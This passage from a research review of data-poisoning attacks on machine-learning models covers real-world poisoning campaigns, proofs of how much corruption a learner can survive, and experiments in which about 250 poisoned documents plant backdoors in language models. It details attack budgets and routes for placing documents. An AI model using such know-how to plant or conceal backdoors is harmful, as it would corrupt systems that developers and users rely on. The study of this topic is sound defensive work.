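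The main fix is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. Six datasets now publish hashes of their images, and Carlini and colleagues gave the most popular download tool an option to check them. However, the check also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in an older dataset, Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million had presumably changed for innocent reasons, and a user who required a match would lose them all. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper (MMC4, RefinedWeb and OBELISC) still had no hashes when Carlini and colleagues updated it.

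Wikipedia's editors undo most vandalism, but developers train on periodic snapshots, and a false edit that is live when a snapshot is taken stays in it even if an editor removes it from the site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could get malicious edits into the snapshot for 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For 35 other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest 25.3%. These estimates leave out bans and limits on how fast one person can edit, and the researchers doubt that a real attacker would get so far. They suggested saving articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors correct it. On English Wikipedia, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but the paper does not report a change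 to the snapshots.

The 6.5% is a share of Wikipedia's articles, not of a language model's whole training set. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) cites it as evidence that attackers can poison web-scale data, and in most of the paper's experiments the attacker writes 0.1% of the training tokens. Whether Wikipedia alone could supply that much depends on the corpus. Carlini and colleagues put Wikipedia at 1.5% of the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, and 6.5% of 1.5% is about 0.1%. But this assumes that the attacker fills every affected article with poisoned text, and changing one sentence per article would produce a far smaller share.

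Wikipedia's share can be much smaller in more recent training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia accounts for 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open corpus for training language models. If an attacker could reach 6.5% of those, that would be about 0.004% of all documents in Dolma 3, less than a twentieth of the figure for the Pile. This comparison may overstate the difference, because documents differ in length and developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training. Even so, an estimate based on the Pile can't safely be applied to a current corpus.

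Graf and colleagues looked instead at comment sections across the web. A comment reaches a training set only if the page accepts comments, the crawler's text extraction keeps them, and the page then survives the developer's filters. They measured each stage on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and multiplied the results:

3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% = 0.13%

A comment aimed at a random page has roughly one chance in 750 of ending up in the training data. In 2025, Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor. To place that many, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. They see no realistic chance of placing documents through advertisements, because the crawler doesn't save their text.

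However, the estimate probably overstates what an attacker could change. Graf and colleagues inserted their comments into saved copies of pages to avoid harming real sites, so the 3.4% counts pages where they detected a comment system, including any where moderators or spam filters would remove the comments. The comments also averaged only 37.5 words. On a page of 1,000 words, a comment of that length poisons the document but makes up less than 4% of its text.

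Besides filtering documents, some developers use a language model to rewrite them before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the signal from attacks based on gibberish or repeated instructions, but kept about two thirds of false or slanted claims. Ordinary-looking falsehoods may therefore survive rewriting better than strange strings of text.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

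To show that data poisoning has worked, someone has to find that the material entered a training set and changed the resulting model. A false claim on the web isn't enough evidence, because chatbots may never use it. A chatbot repeating the claim isn't enough either, because it may have fetched the page with a search tool, which doesn't change its weights.

The best-documented attempt is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that they publish more than three million articles a year. The sites are so awkward for human readers that the Project suspects their main audience is automated. It uses the term "LLM grooming" for mass-producing false stories to influence language models. Leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, a Russian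 organisation under Western sanctions, are more explicit about training. They include reference websites built for developers to scrape into their datasets, according to Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, which draws on Bloomberg reporting.

There is also strong evidence that chatbots retrieve this material. In early 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of cases, and seven cited Pravda articles directly, according to PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein*. A citation suggests that the chatbot found the article through search. When a chatbot repeated a claim without citing anything, the claim could have come from search, from training on Pravda articles, or from training on other sites that carried the same story.

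Later studies found fewer citations of Pravda itself. For *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 election from four AI search assistants. In Russian, 34.6% of the answers cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 4.0% in Latvian. But only 1% of those citations were to the Pravda network, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. The share did not rise before the election, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to how the assistants choose sources. In a much smaller test by the German broadcaster NDR, chatbots cited Pravda in 2 of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. Pravda's German site had published over 800,000 articles by then.

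Propaganda has more influence on chatbots' answers about subjects that few other sites cover. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the disinformation research organisation GDI, tested two models on such subjects, and both repeated false or contested claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of the relevant answers. GDI chose the topics because they lacked mainstream coverage, so the figure doesn't describe chatbots in general. The models were searching the web, so the tests measured retrieval. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) describes a study in which the think tank Demos uses the term "RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) poisoning" for planting pages for chatbots to retrieve, not for corrupting training data.

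Counts of answers and citations from chatbots that can search don't show whether Pravda has changed a model's weights. To show that it had, researchers would need to turn search off and rule out other sources of the same claims. Ideally, they would also compare a model trained with the articles to one trained without them. The network may have affected training, but the evidence is much weaker than the amount it publishes might suggest.

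Some opponents of AI poison data openly. Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, offers website owners faulty code to hide in their pages for crawlers to collect. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports an unnamed member's claim that the people behind it work for large American AI companies. Their stated aim is to damage AI systems in general, so this is an indiscriminate attack. Landymore notes that nobody yet knew how many sites would take part or how easily developers could filter the code out, so the project is evidence only that poisoned data has been published.

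A Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI had 46,000 followers by August 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Coordinated groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Retrieval is again the most likely explanation, since that product summarises search results. The 2016 attack on Tay, a public chatbot that kept learning from its users after release, is a clearer example of outsiders changing what a chatbot had learned.

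Poisoned images have affected image generators in experiments, but there is little sign that they have affected commercial products. *Nightshade* (2023) introduced poisoned images that corrupt a text-to-image model's response to particular prompts. Its creators hope that such tools will push developers to pay for licensed images. The paper shows that the attack is feasible, but not that artists' uploads have damaged a commercial generator. Goldblum and colleagues report that Fawkes, a similar tool for photographs of faces, worked against a classifier trained on small datasets, but that later tests found it ineffective against real-world systems.

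Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used their image attack. They searched two datasets for web addresses that had changed owners and now returned different pictures. The only suspicious case was a site owned by a domain-name trader, which answered every image request with an advertisement.

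## How much corruption a learner can provably survive

Some proofs about data poisoning rule out every attack within a given budget, including attacks nobody has thought of. Others show that above a certain budget, some attack defeats every possible learner. Both limits depend heavily on whether the attacker can choose which records to replace, and on whether the attacker wants to lower overall accuracy or change the answer for one input.

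### Three models of contamination

Let η be the share of training records that the attacker controls. Theorists use three main models, which give the attacker the same share but increasing power over it:

1. Huber contamination, named after the statistician Peter Huber. The attacker fixes a single distribution of fake records in advance. Each training record comes from that distribution with probability η, and from the clean distribution otherwise.
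2. Malicious errors, the model of Valiant and of Kearns and Li. Chance again decides which records the attacker controls, but the attacker can choose each fake record when its turn comes. The attacker knows the correct rule, the clean distribution and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power, but can't see the clean records still to come.
3. Nasty noise. The attacker sees the whole clean training set and then picks which records to replace.

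Suppose 10,000 records include 100 from a rare group, and the corruption rate η is 1%. With malicious errors, the attacker gets about 100 fake records and can use them all to give the rare group a wrong label. These fakes replace clean records at random, so about 99 correct records from the group remain. A nasty attacker can choose which records to replace, so it can remove all 100 correct records and leave only mislabeled examples of the group.

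An insider who can edit a finished dataset has roughly the powers of a nasty attacker. When a stranger publishes fake pages for a crawler to collect, the attack is closer to Huber contamination, because the stranger doesn't see the other records or choose which ones to displace.

### The limit for malicious errors

Kearns and Li proved the e/(1 + e) limit on malicious errors, where e is the error rate the learner must stay below. Their proof constructs two situations with different correct answers but the same training data.

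Take two rules, f and g, that agree on an input u and disagree on an input v. Almost any useful set of candidate rules contains such a pair. Let v make up a share e of the clean data, and u the rest. In the first situation f is correct, and the attacker fills every fake record with v and g's label. In the second g is correct, and the attacker fills every fake record with v and f's label. In the first situation, the two labels for v appear in these proportions:

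correct label: (1 − η) × e

forged label: η

In the second situation the proportions are reversed. If the two proportions, (1 − η) × e and η, are equal, which happens when η = e/(1 + e), both situations produce the same mixture of records and no learner can tell them apart. Whichever label the learner gives v, it is wrong in one of the situations, with an error rate of e.

For an error rate of 5%, the limit is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.76%. Out of 10,000 records, the attacker forges about 476. The other 9,524 are clean, and 5% of them, also about 476, contain v with its correct label. Collecting a million records doesn't help, because both numbers grow a hundredfold.

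The attack in this proof draws its fake examples from one fixed distribution, so the limit also applies to Huber contamination. A learner can weaken the limit by answering v at random. It is then wrong about half the time in both situations, so its expected error is e/2 in each. The exact limit therefore applies only to learners that give one fixed answer per input.

A learner needs more data as the malicious error rate approaches the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* showed that when the rate is Δ below the limit, the learner needs at least on the order of e/Δ² + d/Δ records. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the candidate rules are by the largest number of inputs they can label in every possible combination. With e at 5%, the first term is 500 records when the malicious error rate is one percentage point below the limit, and 50,000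 when it is a tenth of a point below.

### The limit when the attacker chooses which records to replace

A nasty attacker needs about half as many records as a malicious one. If v makes up 5% of a clean set of 10,000 records, 500 of them show v with its correct label. The attacker relabels 250 of these, which leaves 250 with each label. The best error rate that a learner with fixed answers can guarantee against nasty noise is therefore 2η, compared with η/(1 − η) for malicious errors.

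| Error rate the learner must stay below | Limit on malicious errors | Limit on nasty noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 4.76% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 9.09% | 5% |
| 20% | 16.67% | 10% |

A learner with unlimited computing time can get within a constant factor of these limits in both models by trying every candidate rule and keeping the one that agrees with the most records. This search is usually far too slow, so *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* compares the two models for learners that run in a reasonable time.

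If the learner has to work for every possible distribution of clean data, nasty noise is hardly worse than malicious errors. Any fast learner that withstands malicious errors at rate η can be used to build another fast learner that withstands nasty noise at the same rate. The error rate rises from e to slightly over e(1 − η) + η. If e is η/(1 − η), the best possible for malicious errors, the new error rate is about 2η, the best possible for nasty noise.

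If the learner has to work for only one known distribution of inputs, however, nasty noise can be much harder to survive than malicious noise. For any factor, say 1,000, there is a problem that a fast learner can solve accurately with malicious noise at some rate η, but that no fast learner can solve with even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/1,000. The proof assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The problem is built from cryptographic functions and error-correcting codes, so the gap may be much smaller in everyday tasks. The gap shrinks to a factor of two when the learner ignores contradictions, meaning that its output stays the same if somebody adds the same input twice with opposite labels.

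### Attacks on one known test input

In the models above, a single corrupted training set must cause all the errors. A targeted attacker needs the learner to get only one input wrong, and can tailor the poisoned records to that input. Theorists therefore check each test input separately and count it as vulnerable if any corruption within the budget would make the learner get it wrong. The targeted error rate is the share of test inputs that are vulnerable. If the rate is 30%, the attacker could succeed against any input in that 30%, but might need a different poisoned dataset for each one.

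Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) proved in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* that learners can withstand targeted attacks if the number of records the attacker can replace grows more slowly than the training set. For example, the attacker may replace √N of N records, a share that shrinks as N grows. The proof assumes that some candidate rule fits the clean data perfectly and that a learner could find a good rule if there were no attack. With enough data, the learner can then bring the targeted error rate arbitrarily close to zero.

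The simplest defence in their paper trains on a small random sample. Suppose the attacker has replaced 10,000 of 100 million records. If the learner picks 100 records at random, the chance that any of them is poisoned is at most 100 × 10,000/100,000,000, or 1%. If a million of a trillion records are poisoned, the learner can pick 1,000 and the chance falls to at most 0.1%. The learner can therefore use a larger sample at lower risk, even though the attacker has poisoned more records.

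This defence fails if the attacker knows which records the learner will pick. For that case, Gao and colleagues train models on separate parts of the data and take a vote among them, as Levine and Feizi do. If the 100 million records are split into a million parts of 100, the attacker can affect at most 10,000 parts, or 1% of the votes.

The result changes if the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, however small. Gao and colleagues imagine two horizontal circles, one above the other, with every point on the upper circle in one class and every point on the lower circle in the other. A flat plane between them separates the classes. To attack a point on the upper circle, the attacker flips the labels on a short arc around it and on a matching arc on the far side of the lower circle. A plane tilted steeply enough to cut off both arcs fits the altered labels perfectly, so the poisoned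 data look like clean data from a different task. A learner that would eventually learn that other task has to follow the tilted plane and misclassify the target. The attacker could do the same to any point on either circle. With enough data, the targeted error rate therefore approaches 100%, even if the attacker can flip only 0.1% of the labels.

A learner can avoid this failure by giving up some accuracy on clean data. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues proved in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) that the lowest achievable targeted error rate is on the order of d × η, where d is again the VC dimension. For the two circles, d is 3, so an attacker who controls 0.1% of the records can successfully target about 0.3% of inputs, times some constant. This is consistent with the previous result because that result covers only learners whose error on clean data falls to zero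 as the data grow. A learner that reaches Hanneke and colleagues' limit has to ignore the short arc of flipped labels, so it will be wrong about that arc when the labels are genuine.

The factor d comes from the attacker's freedom to choose a different attack for each target. Suppose there are ten rare kinds of input, each making up 1% of the data, and a rule can label each kind independently. An attacker who can replace 0.5% of the records can relabel half the examples of one kind, which leaves the learner with no useful evidence about it. An indiscriminate attacker can do this to only one kind, so 1% of predictions are at risk. A targeted attacker also corrupts only one kind, but always chooses the one the target belongs to, so all ten kinds, or 10% of inputs, are vulnerable.

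The targeted limit is worse when no candidate rule fits the clean data perfectly. Hanneke and colleagues' learner then has an error of at most a constant times the best rule's error, plus a term on the order of d × η. They also showed that an attacker can sometimes force any deterministic learner to make at least twice the best rule's error. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) proves that the error beyond the best rule's can be on the order of the square root of d × η if η is below 1/d. With d at 10 and η at 0.1%, d × η is 1% but its square root is 10%, ignoring constants. One likely reason is that disagreement among the clean labels makes some decisions close enough for a few poisoned records to change.

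### The square-root attack

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved that changing roughly the square root of N records can be enough to make a learner fail on a chosen input. The learner must already have some chance of failing without an attack. Call this chance p. It is the probability that a fresh, clean training set of N records happens to produce a model that gets the chosen input wrong. If the attacker wants the learner to fail with probability at least 1 − q, a sufficient budget is:

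√(N × ln(1/(p × q)))

This holds for any deterministic learner. The replacement records look genuine and have correct labels, so checking labels cannot reveal the attack. The table shows the budget for an attack that succeeds at least 99% of the time.

| Training records | Budget if p is 1% | Budget if p is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 303 (3.0%) | 429 (4.3%) |
| 1 million | 3,035 (0.30%) | 4,292 (0.43%) |
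| 100 million | 30,349 (0.030%) | 42,919 (0.043%) |

The attack works because of concentration of measure, which coin tosses can illustrate. Suppose a training set consists of 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, and the learner fails if there are 4,884 heads or fewer. This happens by chance about 1% of the time. A typical set has about 5,000 heads, so an attacker can make the learner fail by changing about 116 tosses. Changing 232 is enough for any set with at most 5,116 heads, which covers about 99% of sets. In general, the number of heads in N tosses is rarely more than a few multiples of √N from its average, so an attacker can turn almost any training set into a bad one by changing only a few multiples of √N tosses. Mahloujifar and colleagues' theorem extends this to any learner and any definition of a bad outcome, including low overall accuracy.

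The attacker needs to see the whole clean training set before changing anything. Earlier attacks of this kind made each decision without knowing the later records, and could raise the error only in proportion to the share of records they changed. The proof also shows that a nearby bad training set exists but gives no practical way to find it. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) addresses this with attacks that run in polynomial time when the initial chance of failure is not negligible.

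The square-root attack is compatible with Gao and colleagues' theorem, which implies that their learners should withstand a budget that grows only as the square root of N. Their defence makes p extremely small for most inputs, and this raises the budget that the attack needs. If each of a million voting models has a two-thirds chance of getting a particular input right, the chance that a clean training set produces a wrong majority is less than 1 divided by e to the power of 55,000 (where e is about 2.718). With 100 million records, the square-root formula then gives a budget of over two million records, far more than the 10,000 that the vote has to withstand.

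Some inputs may still have a substantial chance of failure, and the square-root attack works on those. Gao and colleagues' theorem allows for a small share of such inputs. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that an input with a substantial p is vulnerable, but Hanneke and colleagues point out that results of this kind don't establish what share of inputs is vulnerable.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

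Wang and colleagues proposed the Lethal Dose Conjecture, a rule for how many poisoned records a task can tolerate. Suppose the best possible learner needs n clean records to get a particular input right with some fixed probability. Under the conjecture, no learner given N records can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisoned ones. With that many changes on average, an attacker can make any learner do no better on that input than picking a label at random.

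If a task needs 500 clean records and the training set has 50,000, N/n is 100. With 100 poisoned records in the set, a random sample of 500 would contain one on average, so even a sample just large enough to learn from would often be contaminated. The rule applies to each input separately. Wang and colleagues use the example of handwritten digits. A 1 is usually easier to recognise than an 8, so n should be larger for the 8 and the lethal dose should be smaller.

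They support the conjecture with an argument about two distributions of records, U and V, that call for different answers to the same question. The total variation distance between them, δ, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. It is also the share of U's records that somebody would have to replace to turn U into V. Wang and colleagues prove two things about it:

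- A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ records to tell U from V with a fixed degree of confidence.
- An attacker can turn N records from U into N records that follow V exactly by replacing δ × N of them on average.

Suppose V is the same as U except that a rare group, 1% of the data, has the opposite label, so δ is 0.01. A learner needs on the order of 100 records to detect the difference, because its sample must include a member of the group. In a training set of 10,000, the attacker has to replace about 100 records, which matches N/n = 10,000/100. (Counting each replacement as a removal and an insertion gives 200, but the conjecture ignores constant factors.) After the attack, the learner has exactly the data it would have received if V had been true, so it cannot tell the two cases apart. Kearns and Li's proof uses the same idea, but here the attacker imitates V completely.

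The attacker has to know the clean distribution, since turning U into V requires knowing how common each kind of record is under both. Wang and colleagues state this assumption. Unlike in the square-root attack, the attacker doesn't need to see the whole training set at once, because they can decide on each record independently.

They also check the conjecture in specific tasks:

- In "instance memorization", a task has m possible inputs with unrelated labels, so the learner must have seen an input to know its label. It needs on the order of m clean records. With 1,000 inputs and 100,000 records, each input appears about 100 times, and an attacker can change its label by relabelling those 100.
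- In "bijection uncovering", the learner can already sort inputs perfectly into k groups and only has to find out which label belongs to which group. It needs on the order of k records, and the attacker has to poison about one record in k. With ten groups, this is on the order of a tenth of the data.
- In a third task, each of k classes forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. The attacker has to poison a share on the order of Δ/k, where Δ measures how much closer the input is to the centre of its own class than to the next centre.

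The difference between the first two tasks suggests that good prior knowledge can protect a learner. A learner that starts with information about which inputs belong together needs fewer clean records, so an attacker must corrupt more records.

The argument does not prove the conjecture in general, because 1/δ is only a minimum for the number of records needed to tell two distributions apart, and noisy labels can push that number far higher. Suppose 51% of the clean records for an input have one label and 49% have the other. A learner needs about 4,100 records for a 90% chance of finding the right majority, so with a million records N/n is about 240. But the majority label leads by 20,000, so the attacker has to relabel thousands of records to make a majority vote no better than a coin toss. If the split is 50.1% to 49.9%, n rises to about 410,000 and N/n falls to 2.4, while the attacker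 still has to relabel hundreds. The ratio of records the attacker must relabel to N/n keeps growing as the split gets closer to even, so no single constant can make the N/n rule correct for labels this noisy. The first two tasks that Wang and colleagues analyse avoid this problem because their labels have no noise. For the bell-shaped classes, they prove only a minimum for n, so the same problem can arise when an input is almost equally far from two centres.

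Hanneke and colleagues' theorem gives the N/n rule firmer support for tasks where some rule fits the clean data perfectly. A learner needs on the order of d clean records to reach a moderate fixed error rate, so n is roughly d. The targeted error rate stays moderate as long as d × η is small, meaning the attacker controls fewer than about N/d records. The theorem proves this N/n scaling for the hardest distribution of data, averaged over test inputs. The conjecture is stronger because it covers every distribution and every individual input.

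Another difficulty is estimating n, which Suya and colleagues point out is usually unknown for real tasks. They also consider the conjecture too pessimistic about indiscriminate attackers who can only add records, because it assumes an attacker who can also delete records and targets only one input. If the conjecture is true, though, defences that split the data and take a vote are within a constant factor of the best possible.

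### Constants, computing time and ordinary learners

Most of these results leave out constants, so a lethal dose "on the order of 100" could be 10 or 1,000. Where proofs do include constants, these can be very large. To guarantee a targeted error rate of 12%, Gao and colleagues' proof requires each model in the vote to reach 1% error. If this takes 1,000 clean records, the proof requires at least a million training records for every poisoned one. The version for an attacker who can also reorder the data multiplies that by 576, so withstanding 100 poisoned records would take at least 57.6 billion records. Practical defences need far less data. With 60,000 training images, Levine and Feizi's vote protected half of the MNIST test images against about 500 insertions.

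Many of the proofs also ignore computing time. Hanneke and colleagues set no limit on the learner's running time, and Kearns and Li set no limit on the attacker's. But Kearns and Li found fast learners that withstand the highest possible rate of malicious errors for some simple rules, such as those that depend only on how many features an input has. For rules that require every feature in a list, they showed that finding a fast learner that comes close to the highest possible rate and outputs a rule of the same type is at least as hard as finding a better fast method for set cover, a classic optimisation problem.

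They also found a general way to make a fast learner more robust. Suppose the learner needs 1,000 clean records. If the malicious error rate is far below one in 1,000, a batch of 1,000 records probably contains no errors, and the learner needs no protection. At a rate of 0.69%, only about one batch in 1,000 is clean, but the learner can train on several thousand batches, test each resulting rule on further records and keep the best. In this example, that raises the tolerable rate by a factor of about seven, the natural logarithm of 1,000, again ignoring constants.

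Ordinary learners can fail at corruption levels far below these limits because they aren't designed to resist poisoning. In the example runs by Biggio and colleagues, one poisoned image among about 100 raised a support vector machine's error rate to 15–20%. Under Kearns and Li's limit, an error rate of 15% becomes unavoidable only when the attacker controls 13% of the records. Similarly, Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor in their language models. This doesn't contradict the N/n rule, because that rule limits what the best defence can withstand and provides no guarantee for standard training.

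Gao and colleagues tried targeted attacks on several standard learners, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to convolutional neural networks, and found that the more accurate ones were often more vulnerable. Dropout and L2 regularisation, two common techniques for reducing overfitting, didn't help. Gao and colleagues suggest that complex models fit individual records more closely, which makes it easier for an attacker to change the model's prediction at a single point.

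## Number or share of poisoned records: experiments on language models

A language model's first and longest stage of training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Researchers studying poisoning at this stage used to assume that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the text. In most of the 2024 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker wrote 0.1% of the tokens. If attacks need a fixed share, they get harder as models grow, because developers train larger models on more text. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

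An attack might instead need a fixed number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text the corpus contains. A larger corpus would then give no protection, and it would offer the attacker more places to put the documents. Zhang and colleagues could not determine from their experiments whether the number or the share matters, because they trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, so 0.1% was always the same number of poisoned tokens.

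In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) held the number of poisoned documents fixed while the corpus grew, to test whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus.

### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. This gave eight combinations of model size and corpus size, with corpora from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They repeated every run with three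 random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The poisoned records were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Researchers can measure this behaviour during pretraining, but they can measure one such as obeying harmful requests only after the model has been trained to refuse them.

The measure was perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. If p is the probability that a model gives to each token in turn, then:

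perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

A text in which every token had a probability of 1/50 would have a perplexity of 50. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts, once with the trigger and once without, and measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because an increase that large meant the text was noticeably degraded.

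With 100 poisoned documents the attack failed. With 250 it succeeded at every model size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, so their share of the corpus shrank as the models grew:

| Model | Training tokens | Share written by the attacker | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
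| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

For the largest model, the old assumption of 0.1% overstated the attacker's work by a factor of about 600.

The final results alone would be coarse evidence that the number of poisoned documents needed is constant across model sizes. Only three numbers of poisoned documents were tested, so the experiments could not detect a threshold that rose from 110 documents for the smallest model to 240 for the largest. Results during training provide finer evidence. Halfway through training, each model has seen half of its poisoned documents, but a larger model has seen far more clean text. Souly and colleagues found that the backdoor appeared at about the same point in training for every model size. In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, the ranges of the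 different models overlapped throughout.

The larger models in the table were also trained on more text. Larger models learn more from each example, so their greater sensitivity to the poison might have offset its dilution. In the extra runs with half and double the usual text, only the amount of clean data changed for each model, and the attack still worked about equally well. This is some evidence against that explanation, but the runs cover only a fourfold range of corpus sizes and only the two smaller models.

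### Changing the share within one model

Another set of experiments used less compute and varied the share much more widely. Souly and colleagues took Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints from partway through training, and resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version from its halfway point. The planted behaviour this time was a switch from English to German. The attacker's share of the new training data ranged from 0.1% to 5% across runs. Runs with very different shares had similar attack success rates once the models had trained on the same number of poisoned examples.

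A model processes its training data in batches and adjusts its weights once per batch. The attack needed more poisoned examples in total when up to half of a batch was poisoned than when the examples were spread thinly across batches. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model must make a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned data, and that packing the examples together wastes some of them. An attacker who publishes documents on the web cannot control how they are batched, and they would normally end up spread out.

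In another test, the researchers fed batches consisting entirely of poisoned examples to Pythia at three points in its training: roughly a quarter of the way through, halfway through and almost at the end. Four batches of 1,024 examples, about 4,100 in total, were enough each time, although by the last point the model had been trained on four times as much clean data as at the first. The number needed barely changed with the amount of clean data, but it was much higher than the 250 documents that sufficed in the other experiment, which tested a different behaviour and delivered the poison in a different way.

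### Fine-tuning and its counterexamples

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on a much smaller set of examples, often pairs of requests and good answers. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. When the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

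They also searched for an equation that fits the results. With n examples in the dataset and b of them poisoned, the equation for Llama was:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

With 30 poisoned examples, the equation gives a success rate of 80% in a dataset of 1,000 and 76% in a dataset of 100,000. The attacker could make up the difference with about three more poisoned examples. The required number therefore grows with the dataset size n, but only roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of n, which is so slow that it hardly matters. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data or to the permitted operations could produce a different equation, so it's safer to read this one as a description of these runs than as a law. Their equation for the Pythia experiments does not contain n.

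A weakness of the Llama experiment is that it matched every poisoned example with exactly one harmful request that lacked the trigger and was followed by a refusal. All the extra clean data consisted of harmless requests. As the dataset grew, poisoned examples fell a hundredfold as a share of the whole but remained half of the harmful requests. A developer's real safety data might contain thousands of refusals and only a few dozen poisoned answers, which the experiment did not test. Its finding that only the number of poisoned examples matters is therefore limited to showing that unrelated data did not dilute this attack.

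Souly and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate experiment, in which they used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when a trigger appeared. Every clean example paired an English question with an English answer, so the clean data directly trained the model not to answer in German without the trigger. In datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. This is better evidence that even relevant clean data doesn't dilute the attack, though the researchers could afford only one or two runs at each setting with the largest dataset.

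The developer's settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model's weights. Lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The order of the training examples also mattered. When all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, its effect mostly disappeared during the clean training that followed. Poison placed entirely at the end worked well with 100 or more examples, unless the developer reduced the learning rate over the course of training, as many do.

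### Whether the backdoor lasts

A backdoor planted in pretraining has to survive everything the developer does afterwards. Souly and colleagues continued to train the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the attacks' success rate slowly fell. All the attacks had started with almost perfect success, but how quickly they weakened depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the data. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The researchers had only three mixtures to compare, so they drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

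They then imitated the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Fine-tuning the German-switching Pythia models on up to 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate almost to zero. In the poisoned GPT-3.5 models, 100 such examples cut it to below 30%. But this training targeted the planted behaviour directly. Developers routinely train models against harmful answers, so that training might similarly weaken a backdoor that produces them. They have no reason to train against an unexpected change of language or gibberish.

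Zhang and colleagues' results suggest the same. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the gibberish backdoor survived both fine-tuning and later training on preferred answers, but backdoors that made models obey harmful requests mostly did not. Those models had at most 7 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 documents is for pretrained models before these later stages, known as post-training. They say they did not test whether their pretraining attacks persist through realistic post-training.

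### A harmful action that survives post-training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor across the whole training sequence. They built an agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by issuing commands, with a backdoor that made it take a fixed harmful action on the user's machine. The attacker could only add documents to the pretraining data. The later stages were all clean, and consisted of fine-tuning on examples, training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning on computer tasks with checkable results.

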